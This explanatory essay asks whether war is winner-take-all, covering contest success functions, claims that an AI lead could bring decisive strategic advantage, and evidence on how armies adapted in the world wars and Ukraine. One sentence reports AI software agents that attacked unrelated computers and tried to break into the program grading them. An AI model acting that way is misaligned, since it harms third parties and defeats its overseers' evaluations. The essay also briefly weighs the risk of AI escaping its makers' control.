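# Is warfare winner-take-all? How logistics, attrition, adaptation and political aims limit military advantages from new technology

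## What it means for a war to be winner-take-all

In a winner-take-all contest, a small lead decides who wins, and the winner gets the whole prize. In an election for a single seat in parliament, for example, one extra vote is enough to win, and the runner-up gets nothing. Whether war works like this matters to any government considering a new weapon. If it does, a modest head start could be worth almost any sacrifice; otherwise, it may only somewhat improve the odds of winning. The question has become pressing again because many people who write about artificial intelligence expect the first state with a clear lead to dominate all the others.

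A contest can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. A raffle gives everything to one ticket-holder, but someone who buys 10% more tickets than anybody else is still unlikely to win. A hundredth of a second can decide a 100-metre final, but the runner who comes second still gets a medal. War can fail to meet either half. A clearly stronger state may still run a fair risk of defeat, and a state that wins may find that it cannot hold or afford most of what it fought for. Dominance through technology requires both halves, and each needs separate evidence.

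Academic papers use "winner-take-all" loosely. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a paper on games in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields, uses the term for the rule that the larger force on a battlefield takes its full value. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) also applies it to lotteries, where extra effort only improves the odds. Claims about military dominance need the stricter sense, in which both conditions hold.

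### The contest success function

Economists describe the first half of the definition with a contest success function, a formula that turns the strength of two sides into a chance of winning. The most common version comes from Gordon Tullock, who wanted to analyse lobbying for government favours. Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same reasoning covers military combat, lawsuits and strikes. If x and y are the strengths of the two sides, the first side's chance of winning is

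p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a given lead in strength raises the chance of winning. Strength can mean troops, money, weapons or a mixture, as long as both sides' strength is measured on the same scale.

Suppose one side has a 10% lead, so that x is 110 and y is 100. At m = 1, its chance of winning is 110/210, or about 52%. At m = 10, the ratio of 1.1 raised to the tenth power is about 2.59, so the chance is 2.59/3.59, or about 72%. As m grows without limit, the chance approaches 100% for any lead, however small. Hirshleifer notes that the combat equations of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer of the First World War period, amount to this extreme case, because in them the larger force (after an adjustment for fighting quality) always wins. As m falls towards zero, each side's chance approaches 50%, whatever their relative strength.

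| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a 10% lead | Chance with twice the rival's strength | Strength needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 81 times the rival's |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 9 times |
| 3 | 57% | 89% | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% | 1.25 times |

The last column is perhaps the most useful for thinking about technology. At m = 1, a state needs nine times its rival's strength for a 90% chance of victory, and few inventions have ever given a state that large an advantage. At m = 10, it needs only a quarter more strength than its rival.

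In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) explain why m differs between contests in terms of luck. Each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor, which might cover the weather, a misread map or a sick commander, and the side with the better performance wins. If the random factor follows a particular statistical distribution, the result is exactly Tullock's formula, and m is high when luck varies little. The kind of fighting matters too. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) repeats a suggestion that m is above 1 in conventional war and below 1 in guerrilla war. That seems plausible, since an army cannot use its full strength against people it cannot find, but it also means that a weaker side may be able to lower m by choosing how to fight.

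Technology can enter the formula in two ways. It may simply add to strength, as when a better rifle makes 100 soldiers count for 110. Or it may tilt the whole contest. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use a weight ψ, between 0 and 1, for an edge of this second kind, which could equally come from favourable geography:

p = ψx^m / (ψx^m + (1 − ψ)y^m)

With ψ = 0.6, a side whose forces merely equal the enemy's wins 60% of the time. The enemy can restore even odds by fielding more, which is an example of an offset: making up for an enemy's advantage of one kind with an advantage of another kind. At m = 1 the enemy needs 50% more forces to do it. At m = 10 it needs only 4% more. High decisiveness is therefore not always good news for the inventor, because where mass counts heavily a small surplus of mass cancels a fixed technical edge. (If the technology multiplies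 strength instead, the enemy must match the multiple in full, whatever m is.)

### A chance of victory or a share of the prize

Hirshleifer allows p to be read either as the probability that one side wins everything or as the proportion of the prize that each side gets. A p of 52% may mean that the stronger state takes the whole prize 52 times in 100, or that it gets 52% of the territory, trade or influence in dispute and its rival keeps 48%. Each side's average share is the same under both readings, but the weaker state faces a 52% chance of losing everything under the first and a settlement slightly worse than an even split under the second.

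How the prize is awarded also affects how hard people compete. Cason and colleagues calculated how much effort two self-interested contestants should put in for a prize of 100 under three sets of rules, with performance depending on effort and a moderate amount of chance. When the better performer takes everything, each should put in an effort of 70.7, which costs as much as they can expect to win. When the prize goes by lottery or is shared in proportion to performance, each should put in 34.6 and can expect a net gain of 38. Although the lottery and the sharing rule are equivalent in theory, people in the laboratory spent more in the lottery and ended up with lower and more unequal payoffs. Governments are very different from experimental subjects playing for small sums, but the direction of the result suggests that rivals who believe the winner will take everything have reason to spend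 heavily on the contest, whether or not the belief is correct.

Bargaining can turn a chance of winning a war into a share of the spoils. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a strong state with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. Both do better if the weak state hands over 80% of the expected spoils without a fight, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Skaperdas and Vaidya likewise treat peace settlements and cold wars as outcomes that depend on what would happen in a hot war. Bargaining can fail when the two governments judge their chances differently, often because each knows things about its own forces that it will not reveal, or when neither can trust the other to keep the terms later.

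Even without a bargain, the loser may keep something. Hirshleifer observes that a victor has to locate and extract the spoils, which is costly even when nobody resists. Tullock's formula leaves no room for this, because a side that commits nothing to the contest gets nothing. Hirshleifer therefore proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths and not on their ratio:

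p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k plays roughly the same role as m. In one of Hirshleifer's numerical examples, a contestant who values the prize at 400 commits about 66 units of effort, while an opponent who values it at 100 commits none but still keeps 6.7% of the prize. Hirshleifer expected this version to suit wars with sanctuaries and refuges, poor information, and a victor prone to fatigue and distraction. He expected the ratio version to suit conditions closer to an open, uniform battlefield.

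The two formulas treat army size differently. Two soldiers against one have the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000 under the ratio formula, but the same odds as 1,001 against 1,000 under the difference formula, which is hard to believe of a battle. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, fitted both formulas to records of 315 seventeenth-century European battles and found that the ratio formula fit better. The records include who won each battle and how many fought in it, but not what the winners kept, so this result is little evidence about the prize.

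A war can also end without a winner. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) describes a version with an extra constant in the denominator, which gives a draw some probability. A draw can leave both sides in the same bargaining position as before the fighting, except for their losses.

### From battles to wars

What counts as winning depends on the level of war. The tactical level covers how units move, shoot and take cover in a battle. At the operational level, commanders link battles and movements into a campaign. At the strategic level, a state uses its campaigns, economy, alliances and diplomacy to get what it went to war for. The Dupuy Institute's *The Hierarchy of Combat* sets out a finer scale used by the American soldier and historian Trevor Dupuy: war, campaign, battle, engagement, action and duel.

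Success at one level of war does not always carry over to the next. In 216 BC the Carthaginian general Hannibal surrounded and destroyed a larger Roman army at Cannae, one of the most complete tactical victories on record. Several of Rome's allies in southern Italy went over to Carthage, but the Romans refused to negotiate and raised new legions. They eventually invaded Africa, where they beat Hannibal in 202 BC and dictated the peace.

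Technical improvements at one level of war can likewise fail to carry over to the next. An essay from the Hoover Institution repeats Dupuy's figures that Napoleon's army covered about 14 kilometres a day on its march to Moscow in 1812, and Hitler's armoured forces about 10 in 1941. The comparison is rough, since the Russians spent much of the 1812 campaign retreating. But the engine had changed what a unit could do in an afternoon far more than it had changed the pace of an invasion.

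The distinction matters for m because nearly all the measurements come from battles. Hwang estimated a decisiveness of about 0.70 for his European battles, measuring strength by the number of soldiers, and about 3.4 for 188 engagements of the Second World War. By the formula, a side with a 10% lead in strength has a 52% chance of winning in the older battles and 58% in the later ones. A side with twice the enemy's strength has a 62% chance in the older battles and 91% in the later ones. Industrial war may have become more decisive, but the two estimates are not directly comparable because they measure strength differently. The Second World War data use ratios of "combat power", a composite score, whereas the number of soldiers leaves out guns, training and ground. A crude measure of strength usually makes strength look less important than it was.

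Jia and Skaperdas also warn that the historians who scored the armies in Dupuy's database, the source of the wartime figures, already knew who had won. They cite evidence that the resulting bias is not severe, but it could still affect a finding from the same database that they reproduce from Rotte and Schmidt. Superior leadership raised an attacker's chance of success by about 45 percentage points, while superior technology had no measurable effect. Historians might rate an army's leadership highly because it won, so the leadership estimate may be too high. It is harder to see why hindsight would hide an effect of technology.

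A low m in battle could still produce a high m in war if battles simply added up. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) models a contest of this general kind, in which a sequence of battles determines who gets the prize. At m = 3.4, a side with a 10% lead has a 58% chance of winning each battle. If the first side to win four battles wins the war, and earlier results don't change the odds in later battles, the stronger side wins the war about 67% of the time, the same chance it would have in a single battle with an m of about 7.5. A longer series would favour the stronger side further, because repetition averages out luck.

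Losses in one battle carry over to the next, and much of war is attrition, which means destroying an enemy's people and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them. A winner may also capture resources and grow stronger. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, concludes that because each success makes further success easier, one side is likely to end up dominant in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, argues that a world of independent rivals with no authority above them lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns. On that reasoning, the long survival of many separate states suggests that m has usually been modest, although alliances against the strongest state could also explain their survival.

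Other factors work against the stronger side. A loser may have reserves, allies or distance to fall back on, as Rome did after Cannae, and then the number of battles each side has won is a poor guide to who will win the war. The war may also be limited, meaning that a state fights it for less than the enemy's overthrow or with less than all its means. If war is an instrument of policy, as the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz held, then how much the winner gains is partly a political choice, and a government may stop well short of what its army could take.

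A rough calculation combines the two halves of winner-take-all. A state that attacks to seize something worth V can expect to gain p × s × V before subtracting the costs of the war, where p is its chance of victory and s is the fraction of the prize that a victor can take and keep. With a 72% chance of victory and an s of one half, the expected gain is 36% of the prize. A better weapon may raise p considerably without changing s. The case for dominance through a technological lead therefore depends on how large m is in real wars, as opposed to single battles, and on how much of the prize a winner can take.

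## The argument that a lead in AI would decide everything

Most military inventions improve one kind of fighting, so a state that falls behind in tanks may still be ahead at sea. People who expect artificial intelligence to be different usually argue that it could speed up invention itself, putting its owner ahead in every kind of weapon at once. If that lead were large enough, it would hardly matter how decisive war is. By the contest formula, a state with 100 times its rival's strength has a 99% chance of winning even at m = 1. People who make this argument still have to show that a small lead in time would produce such a large lead in strength, and that the winner could then take and keep the whole prize.

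### From a head start to world domination

The usual term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means superiority large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Bostrom thought a great deal depends on how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If that takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second has started. If it takes decades, several projects are likely to advance side by side, and none may ever get far enough ahead to dominate the others.

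Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued that a lead in AI could be militarily decisive in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, a state could run billions of artificial researchers and make decades of military progress in a few years. Robots would then build many more factories. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. At 30% a year, an economy becomes nearly 14 times larger in a decade, while a rival growing at 5% becomes only 1.6 times larger, so the leader would have more weapons as well as better ones. He expects a lead of one to three years to matter as much as the American-led coalition's technical edge over Iraq in 1991. If AI improves fast enough, he thinks a lead of "mere months" might be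 enough, because systems could go from roughly human-level to far superior in that time.

Aschenbrenner thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the state that fell behind. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this down, but argues that a decisive advantage does not require anything godlike.

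*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority that a lead in AI might give a state. Subnuclear dominance is the ability to subdue rivals without nuclear weapons while their nuclear deterrent still works. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure might provide it, and so might a new generation of drones. A strategic monopoly is dominance so complete that it also cancels the deterrent, for example because submarines can no longer hide in the ocean. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a state that has lost control of its power grid but still has working nuclear missiles can refuse at least some demands. Many claims about AI and hacking or drones therefore support subnuclear dominance at most.

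Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, oppose a race to superintelligence, but they set out the conditions under which a state could win one. The improvement in military capability must be extremely rapid or come in a single leap, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one by developing their own AI. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence. And if rivals can see early on where a project is heading, they may interfere before it gets there. Katzke and Futerman then argue that these conditions are reasons not to race. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would give rivals a reason to attack the project, would endanger its makers if they lost control of it, and would give whoever ran it enormous power at home.

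### Five premises

Put together, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. The leading state's advantage in AI grows.
2. The state turns it into weapons before rivals catch up.
3. Those weapons defeat all enemy forces, nuclear ones included.
4. Defeating the enemy's forces gives the winner political control.
5. That control lasts.

If each of the five steps were 80% likely given the ones before it, all five would be true about a third of the time. Someone could therefore find every step fairly convincing and still doubt the conclusion. The 80% figure is only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as a rival giving in without a fight because it expected to lose.

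The record on the first premise is mixed so far. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the best Chinese models two to three months behind American ones in 2026, down from more than a year. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap that year at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. The gap can disappear on a single test. In Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, the economist Noah Smith reports that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, though he still considers American models better overall.

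Computing power gives more support to the idea of a growing lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much of it as China, while 80,000 Hours puts the figure at 16. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more of the research, extra computing power will provide extra researchers and experiments, and eventually extra workers for the economy and the army. So far, though, this advantage has produced a lead of only about half a year. 80,000 Hours attributes China's ability to keep up partly to American chips, so the lead might grow if China lost access to them.

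### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a lead in AI could become decisive even without a sudden leap. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he followed the AI researcher Paul Christiano in assuming that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

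The argument starts from history. Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have stood about 400 Elo points above the entire world of 1910. In chess, a player with that advantage wins about 90% of the time. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead at the old pace. Leads of that length are not unusual for well-funded technology projects.

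A project could get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's model, each project either publishes a discovery or hoards it. The leader can use everything that others publish and its own secrets, so it has more to work with than any single rival. Leaks would reduce the lead, but Kokotajlo did not expect spying to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

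One commenter objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel. Germany in 1939 depended on foreign trade and had small reserves, and the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel or steel for its army. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany would have overrun western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganised within a year or two, but then conceded that the commenter might be right. Another commenter pointed out that the figure of 30 years comes from large states. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have to double some 17 times to match it.

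Kokotajlo later found a different mistake, which he thought none of the commenters had noticed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 50 new ones a year, the rival is two years behind. If everybody then works ten times faster, the rival discovers 500 a year, and the same 100 ideas give a lead of only about ten weeks. The leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay two years ahead, and it is unlikely to accumulate that many if most of its progress comes from published work that its rivals can also read. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead during such an acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

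He withdrew the argument but still thought a decisive lead was possible, and more likely with AI than with earlier technologies. He thought it would probably still be enough for one company to do about 30% of the important research at the outset. But the correction removes the main appeal of the original argument, the idea that speed alone would make an ordinary lead overwhelming. If everyone progresses faster, the leader stays about where it was relative to its rivals. To pull ahead, it has to speed up more than they do, through secrecy or something they cannot easily get, such as computing power.

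### Getting from better AI to better weapons

Even a growing lead in AI gives a military advantage only if the armed forces adopt the technology before rivals catch up. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless in military terms, because armies take years to absorb AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, compares AI with the tank and argues that a country can invent a technology and still lose to a rival that learns to use it faster. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) expects most discoveries made with AI to come from private companies and universities and to spread rapidly, including to America's rivals, which would leave Washington little time to put each one to use.

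Hacking might be an exception, since it needs no new factories or retrained brigades. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had deployed those systems widely. Smith worries about a smaller attack. If China had the best model, and that model could break into any network a weaker one defends, China could erase Americans' savings, and the United States could neither hack back nor sensibly answer with nuclear weapons. Smith acknowledges that cyberwarfare has not yet decided a war. Erasing savings would cause chaos, but it would not by itself defeat an army.

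In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at the research institute RAND predict that AI will make targets easier to find by combining data from many sensors, but that armies will adapt by using AI to run more elaborate deceptions. In cyberspace, they expect AI to help defenders make military networks more resilient in the long term, though attackers will always get in sometimes. They warn the United States against planning on an unassailable first-mover advantage. They call their assessment preliminary, and it covers changes already under way rather than anything like Aschenbrenner's billions of artificial scientists.

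The nuclear part of the argument has to meet a much higher standard than the rest. Aschenbrenner mentions the night in April 2024 when Israel and its allies intercepted about 99% of some 300 Iranian drones and missiles. That is an excellent result in a conventional war, but if the weapons had been nuclear, the 1% that got through would have meant about three nuclear explosions. A strategic monopoly would have to be close to perfect, and its owner would have to be confident of that before ever using it.

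### Control after victory

The commenter who expected Kokotajlo's German tanks to run out of fuel also brought up Afghanistan. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s. The technical gap was about as wide as the one Kokotajlo had imagined, and the invasion still ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but was not sure what it implied for AI.

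Aschenbrenner's chapter suggests the reply that AI would also carry out the occupation. Past conquerors needed soldiers to patrol the streets and local people willing to cooperate. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police officers, with mass surveillance and AI systems that assess every citizen for signs of dissent. If such machines worked, Afghanistan would be a poor guide. But they would have to be invented in addition to the weapons, and the winner would need huge numbers of them in a hostile country.

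People who use Bostrom's term also have different outcomes in mind. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on how China might respond to an American superintelligence, counts China as almost totally disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or if China is no longer a great power. These are very different, since a country can lose its great-power status and still govern itself, as Britain did in the twentieth century. The essay also points out that developing superintelligence a week before China would not make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities rather than on who develops it first.

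Those who think control would last argue that dictators have always depended on people who could turn against them, whereas an army and police force of obedient machines would not rebel or stage a coup. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. All of this assumes that the machines obey. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes an investigation by the AI evaluator METR, published in August 2026, into a group of OpenAI's software agents that attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. This was far less serious than a coup, but Katzke and Futerman observe that an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces is also a threat to the state that built it.

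### Lohn's chain from AI to winnings

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discusses many of the same issues without assuming superintelligence. In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (September 2026), Lohn describes a chain from AI superiority to winnings, such as profit or military victory. A country has to develop and deploy AI, and the AI has to provide a specific competitive advantage. The country then needs a theory of victory, which is a plan for turning that advantage into success despite an adversary's efforts to prevent it. The chain can break at many points before the country gets the winnings.

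AI has too many uses to assess one by one, so Lohn examines eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. AI's contribution can be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. More intelligence helps only when a game leaves room for better play. A chess program will beat any human player, but even a perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a careful child, who can always force a draw.

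Lohn expects AI to bring some decisive advantages, but not many. Limits unrelated to AI will get in the way, as will bottlenecks. For example, better targeting software is of little use to an army that has run out of missiles. Adversaries will also develop countermeasures, and one side's superiority in AI may be too small and short-lived to decide much. Aschenbrenner would presumably accept this last point for today's models but deny it for superintelligence. Bottlenecks and countermeasures are harder to dismiss, since even a far more intelligent system would need factories and would face opponents with AI of their own.

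Even a decisive advantage may not bring victory, and Lohn distinguishes six theories of how it could. One is cooperation, in which countries share the supply chain and the rewards. Another is dominance, in which a stronger competitor imposes its will on a weaker one that can do little about it. Lohn considers this the main American approach to AI, both in geopolitics and among companies. The United States has also relied on denial, keeping adversaries from achieving their goals, for example by restricting chip exports. The argument that a lead in AI would bring world domination depends on dominance alone. But a weaker state may be content with denial, which is usually easier than carrying out a plan of its own.

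### The claim in policy

American officials describe AI as a race, but they don't always claim that a lead would decide everything. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the passage quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the winner would be able to set technical standards and would gain broad economic and military benefits. Those are good reasons to want a lead, but they are far less than control over other countries.

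On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy for the American armed forces. He has called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and said that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI whose goals are imperfectly aligned with those of its users. That view makes some sense if the main obstacle is the one Buchanan describes, an army that adopts new technology too slowly, but less sense if the winner's control depends on the AI obeying.

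When a journalist in Ireland asked President Donald Trump on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

The journalist's question followed *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that companies must slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. But he also wants democracies to stay ahead of China, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. In an earlier essay, which Katzke and Futerman quote, he hoped that AI would give democracies "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

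In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Bauschard adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, there would be little reason to assume that the United States still controlled it. Parrack offers Amodei some practical support, arguing that if America's real advantage is its computing power and not a few months of research, it could slow down somewhat without losing its lead.

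How much governments believe the winner of an AI race would gain affects what they can agree on. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI. The outcome depends on how far apart the two countries are in the race, how much the winner gains, how harmful it would be to lose control of the AI, and how sure anyone is that the prize exists. The more the winner stands to gain, the fewer the conditions under which either country would rationally agree to hold back. Trump and Bessent say the winner would gain everything, which in the model leaves the least room for an agreement.

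## How armies blunt new weapons by changing how they fight

An army can reduce its losses to a deadlier weapon without inventing new technology. If its soldiers spread out, dig in, move at night or attack somewhere else, the weapon kills far fewer of them than its designers hoped. The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks such choices explain more about who wins battles than numbers or technology do. He calls the way an army uses its troops and weapons "force employment". If he is right, a technological lead is worth much less against an army that fights well than against one that fights badly.

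### Learning to survive, 1914 to 1918

European armies went to war in 1914 expecting to attack with dense lines of infantry. A machine gun of the time fired around 500 rounds a minute, and field guns could sweep open ground with shrapnel, so the attackers suffered very heavy losses. The survivors dug trenches, and generals tried to destroy the trenches with shellfire before sending the infantry across. Before the Battle of the Somme in 1916, British guns fired about 1.5 million shells in a week. Many German machine-gunners waited in deep dugouts and climbed out when the shelling moved on. The British army had more than 57,000 casualties on the first day.

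Both sides developed better methods piecemeal over the next two years. Gunners stopped trying to destroy every position and aimed instead to suppress the defenders, keeping their heads down for the few minutes the infantry needed to cross. In a creeping barrage, the line of bursting shells moved forward in steps and the infantry followed close behind. The infantry also stopped advancing in long lines and moved in small groups with their own light machine guns and grenades. One group fired while another rushed to the next shell hole, so enemy machine-gunners had only a few seconds to aim at each man. Sergeants decided on the spot where to go.

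Defenders changed just as much. In the winter of 1916–17 the German army thinned out its front line, moved most of its troops further back, where enemy gunners could not easily see or reach them, and kept reserves behind them to counter-attack. Attackers could still take the first trench, but by then they were tired and out of touch with their own artillery, and they faced fresh troops who had come up by train. Biddle (2022) argues in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* that since at least 1917 a supplied defence of this kind has been very hard to break through, and harder still for an attacker without control of the air.

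Britain first used tanks in 1916, and they met countermeasures almost at once. According to The National Interest's *Drones Have Not Yet Killed Armored Warfare*, the German general Heinz Guderian's studies of tank attacks in 1917 and 1918 show that tanks have never faced deadlier defences than they did in those years. The defenders needed no new invention; they dug ditches and aimed ordinary artillery straight at the tanks.

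The war sped up a dispersal of troops that was already under way. The Dupuy Institute finds that units have spread out more and more since the Napoleonic Wars in response to deadlier weapons, and that this has reduced casualties in a given area. By Trevor Dupuy's figures, 100,000 soldiers occupied about 20 square kilometres in Napoleon's time, 250 in the First World War and 2,750 in the Second. In a 1964 study for the US Army, summarised by the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy found that average daily casualty rates in battle fell as weapons became more lethal.

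### Same weapons, different losses

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle calls the methods that emerged in 1917 and 1918 the "modern system". For small units, it means cover, concealment, dispersion, suppression and independent movement, with infantry, tanks and artillery working together. For a whole army, it means depth, reserves and massing troops only where they are most needed.

A made-up example shows why these habits matter more as weapons improve. Suppose an old gun kills 2% of exposed soldiers in an hour and a new one kills 20%. An army with half its soldiers exposed would lose 1% of its strength an hour to the old gun and 10% to the new one. An army that exposes only 5% of its soldiers would lose 0.1% to the old gun and 1% to the new one. If this second army adapts again and exposes only 0.5%, its losses fall back to 0.1%. Biddle concludes that improving weapons have widened the gap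 between armies that can use the modern system and armies that can't, but have changed surprisingly little in fights between two armies that can. The benefit of having more soldiers also depends on the modern system, since a large army that cannot hide may lose its soldiers before it can use its advantage in numbers.

In Biddle's cases, armies with similar equipment got very different results. Massed tanks broke through shallow or badly prepared defences in France in 1940 and in the Sinai in 1967. They made very slow progress against deep defences at Kursk in 1943, in Normandy during Operation Goodwood in 1944, and outside the Iranian cities of Khorramshahr and Abadan in 1980–81.

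Ukraine's two offensives in the autumn of 2022 come closer to a controlled comparison, because the same armies fought with the same kinds of weapons in the same weeks. At Kharkiv, the Ukrainians attacked a thin Russian line with little behind it and retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in under two weeks. At Kherson, they attacked deep, prepared positions and made only limited progress for over a month, with heavy casualties. Russia had also put its better units in Kherson, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of good troops. Still, the similarity in weapons makes it hard to attribute either result to technology.

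Biddle argues that some armies haven't adopted the modern system, despite its effectiveness, because it is difficult. Troops defending in depth have to give ground and then counter-attack at the right moment, and scattered soldiers must keep fighting when no officer can see them. Armies with poor training or little commitment to the cause often cannot do this.

Biddle's theory could become circular, because a historian can always decide after a breakthrough that the defence must have been bad. Dupuy's scores for leadership have a similar problem. Biddle's theory is easier to test, because anyone can count trenches and reserves before the attack begins. But he also gives a large role to skill and motivation, which are much harder to measure in advance.

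### How far apart opponents usually are

The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) reports Biddle's finding that in land wars from 1956 to 1992, the two sides' military technology differed in age by less than three years on average. Such a small gap can hardly explain why some of these wars ended in a week and others lasted years. Scharre takes the finding as evidence that methods matter more on the battlefield than the most advanced equipment.

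The average is weaker evidence about what a large gap would do. States that are far behind may give in rather than fight, which would keep the most lopsided contests out of the data. The period also ends before the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. Kokotajlo's argument about AI concerned a gap of 30 years, ten times the average in Biddle's wars, and wars between armies with nearly equal weapons can't settle what a gap that large would do. The finding does show that such gaps have been unusual among states that went to war.

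### Losses in Ukraine and in the world wars

In an August 2023 Military Times article, Biddle compared losses in Ukraine with those of the world wars to test whether drones and guided weapons had transformed war. As the table shows, tank losses had been far heavier in the past than in Ukraine, where each side had lost more than half of its original tanks in a year and a half. Many people had taken the losses in Ukraine as proof that the tank was finished.

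| Army and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it started with |
|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine, each, February 2022 to August 2023 | more than 50% |
| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| Britain, four days at Amiens, 1918 | 98% |

(A share above 100% is possible because factories kept delivering new tanks.)

Biddle also compared casualties from artillery across wars. If Ukraine's estimate of Russian casualties was right and shells caused 85% of them, then every hundred Ukrainian rounds killed or wounded about eight Russians. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle describes this as evolution rather than revolution, with casualties per hundred rounds rising steadily by about 0.05 a year.

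The weakness of the tank comparison is that loss rates don't measure what armies give up by hiding. A tank that stays under camouflage ten kilometres from the front is unlikely to be lost, but it isn't helping anyone advance either. Low losses can mean that a new weapon is ineffective, or that it is so effective that nobody dares to move. Biddle's theory allows for this, since he expects armies to survive by exposing themselves less.

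The artillery figure depends heavily on the Ukrainian government's count of Russian casualties. If the true number were half as large, the rate would be about four casualties per hundred rounds, hardly more than in the Second World War. An overcount would therefore strengthen Biddle's case.

### Have drones changed the pattern?

Small attack drones became the main killer at the front only after Biddle made these comparisons. In an essay in *War and the Modern Battlefield* (Jones and Daniels, 2025), the historian Eliot Cohen argues that a purely evolutionary account of war no longer suffices. Ukraine started the war with a few hundred drones and now builds millions a year, an increase that Cohen considers to have become a change in kind. Drones have paralysed vehicle movement near the front. Scharre adds that the drones constantly overhead make it hard for either side to gather a large force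 in one place.

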